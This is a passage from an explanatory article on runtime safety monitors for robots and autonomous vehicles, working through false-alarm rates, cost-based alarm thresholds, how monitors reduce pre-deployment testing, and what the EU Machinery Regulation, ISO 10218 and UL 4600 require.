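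Zhao, Robu and colleagues describe their monitor as independent of the planner and call this "defence in depth", a principle from the design of safety-critical systems. But the independence is only partial, because the Markov chain uses the planner's policy and its top layer can come from the planner's model. A wrong assumption about how the vehicle moves could therefore affect both the planner and the monitor. Running them as separate software on the same computer does not remove this weakness, but a different sensor, such as a simple distance sensor alongside the camera, would help more.

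### Why most alarms may be false

Even a good monitor can give mostly false alarms if dangerous missions are rare. Suppose 1% of missions are dangerous, and the monitor catches 95% of those but also raises an alarm on 5% of the safe ones. In 10,000 missions, the numbers are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous missions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe missions | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
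| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms (16%) are real. The monitor is still informative, because an alarm raises the probability of danger from 1% to 16%, and silence lowers it to 0.05%. But an operator who expects 95% of the alarms from a "95% accurate" monitor to be real will be disappointed, and may start to ignore the monitor after many false alarms.

With weaker monitors, a smaller share of alarms are real. If 1% of runs failed, a monitor with the 72% detection rate and 16% false-alarm rate that Römer and colleagues measured would raise alarms of which only about 4% were real.

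Frequent checks make the problem worse. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) note in *What "Safe Robot" Means* that a robot making 10,000 movements a day still makes 100 mistakes if it acts as intended 99% of the time. A monitor that checked each movement separately, with the error rates above, would raise 495 false alarms a day, about one every three minutes. Such a monitor needs a far lower false-alarm rate per check.

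### Setting the threshold from the costs

Whether 495 false alarms are too many depends on what they cost. Let F be the cost of an unnecessary response and M the loss that a timely response prevents. If the probability of danger is p, responding is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means

p > F / (F + M).

If abandoning a mission costs $2,000 and a broken chain costs $200,000, the vehicle should abandon the mission whenever the probability of danger exceeds about 1%. If abandoning it costs $20,000, because a ship has to return later, the threshold rises to about 9%.

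We can compare the monitor above with a less sensitive setting that catches 80% of dangerous missions and gives false alarms on 1% of safe ones. The costs are for 10,000 missions and exclude the cost of abandoning missions that really were dangerous.

| | Sensitive setting | Less sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Missed dangers | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 495 | 99 |
| Total cost at $2,000 per false alarm | $1.99 million | $4.20 million |
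| Total cost at $20,000 per false alarm | $10.90 million | $5.98 million |

Which setting is better depends on how harmful a false alarm is. The sensitive setting adds 411 alarms, of which 15 (3.6%) are real, so it is the better choice when the threshold is 1% but not when it is 9%. An engineer using only the average share of real alarms, 16%, would choose the sensitive setting in both cases and be wrong in the second.

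The formula also shows why a robot should have more than one response. Slowing down costs less than abandoning the mission, so it is worthwhile at a lower probability of danger. A late alarm is worth less because the response prevents less of the loss. All of this depends on accurate probabilities. A monitor designed to report the worst case will respond more often than these costs justify, unless the engineers allow for this when they set the threshold. Money is also a poor measure of harm to people, so engineers may have to set a safety limit first and use costs only to choose among the settings that meet it.

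### How much testing a monitor can replace

Desai and colleagues left one requirement to the monitor, but engineers still have to verify before deployment that the drone responds safely whenever it leaves its tube. This is often easier than showing that it never leaves, because the response can be simple and the engineers can trigger it deliberately.

An example shows how much easier. Suppose the engineers must show that at most 0.05% of missions end in damage. With 95% confidence and no other information, this takes 5,990 missions without damage. With a monitor, they can split the claim in two:

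- At most 1% of missions become dangerous, for example because the vehicle comes too close to a chain. This takes 368 missions without a dangerous situation.
- The monitor and the response together prevent damage in at least 95% of dangerous situations. This takes 72 staged dangers without a failure.

Multiplying 1% by 5% gives the required 0.05%. Each part holds with 97.5% confidence, so the combined claim holds with at least 95%. This takes 440 trials in total instead of 5,990.

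The saving in testing depends on staging dangers like those the vehicle will actually meet. If the engineers steer the vehicle toward chains in clear water, while real dangers arise mostly in murky water, the 72 successes prove little about performance in service. The argument also fails if the engineers later change the monitor or the response without repeating the tests. If these conditions are met, and the engineers verify the monitor and its response as carefully as any other safety device, the monitor can replace a large amount of testing.

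### What the standards and rules require

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers to assess risks and reduce them in a fixed order. They must first eliminate hazards through design or, if that is impossible, minimize the risks. They must then add protective measures against the remaining risks, and finally inform users of any that are left. The regulation's definition of a safety component includes software, so a monitor that stops a machine could count as a protective measure. But because design comes first, a manufacturer cannot use a monitor to excuse a hazard that a better design would remove, such as the faulty node in the assembly robot. The regulation also requires emergency stops to be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them".

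The regulation also requires some checks in service. Where relevant, autonomous mobile machinery must have a supervisory function that alerts a person to "present or impending" dangerous situations. The machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive. The supervisor may only stop or start the machine remotely, or move it to a safe position and state. The machine's control system must perform the safety functions by itself. For machinery with self-evolving behavior, the manufacturer must make it possible to record the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems and to keep these data for a year.

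A monitor that learns may need outside approval. According to *Regulation on machinery products*, a European Parliament summary, an independent body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partially self-evolving behavior. This could apply to a failure detector that keeps learning in service and can stop the robot.

ISO 10218 is the main international standard for factory robots. Its first part, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), lists several runtime checks among the robot's safety functions, including monitoring of its speed and its distance from people. A separate clause covers verification and validation, so the standard includes checks both during execution and before deployment. It does not apply to most of the robots discussed here, because its scope excludes underwater, airborne and medical robots, as well as service robots in places open to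 the public.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, instead requires a safety case. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) describes this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. According to the scope text in the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, the standard covers operations and the collection of field data, and a safety case can combine different kinds of argument. Data from a monitor can therefore be part of the evidence. However, UL states that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable levels of risk. A manufacturer who wants to test less because the robot has a monitor must justify doing so in the safety case.
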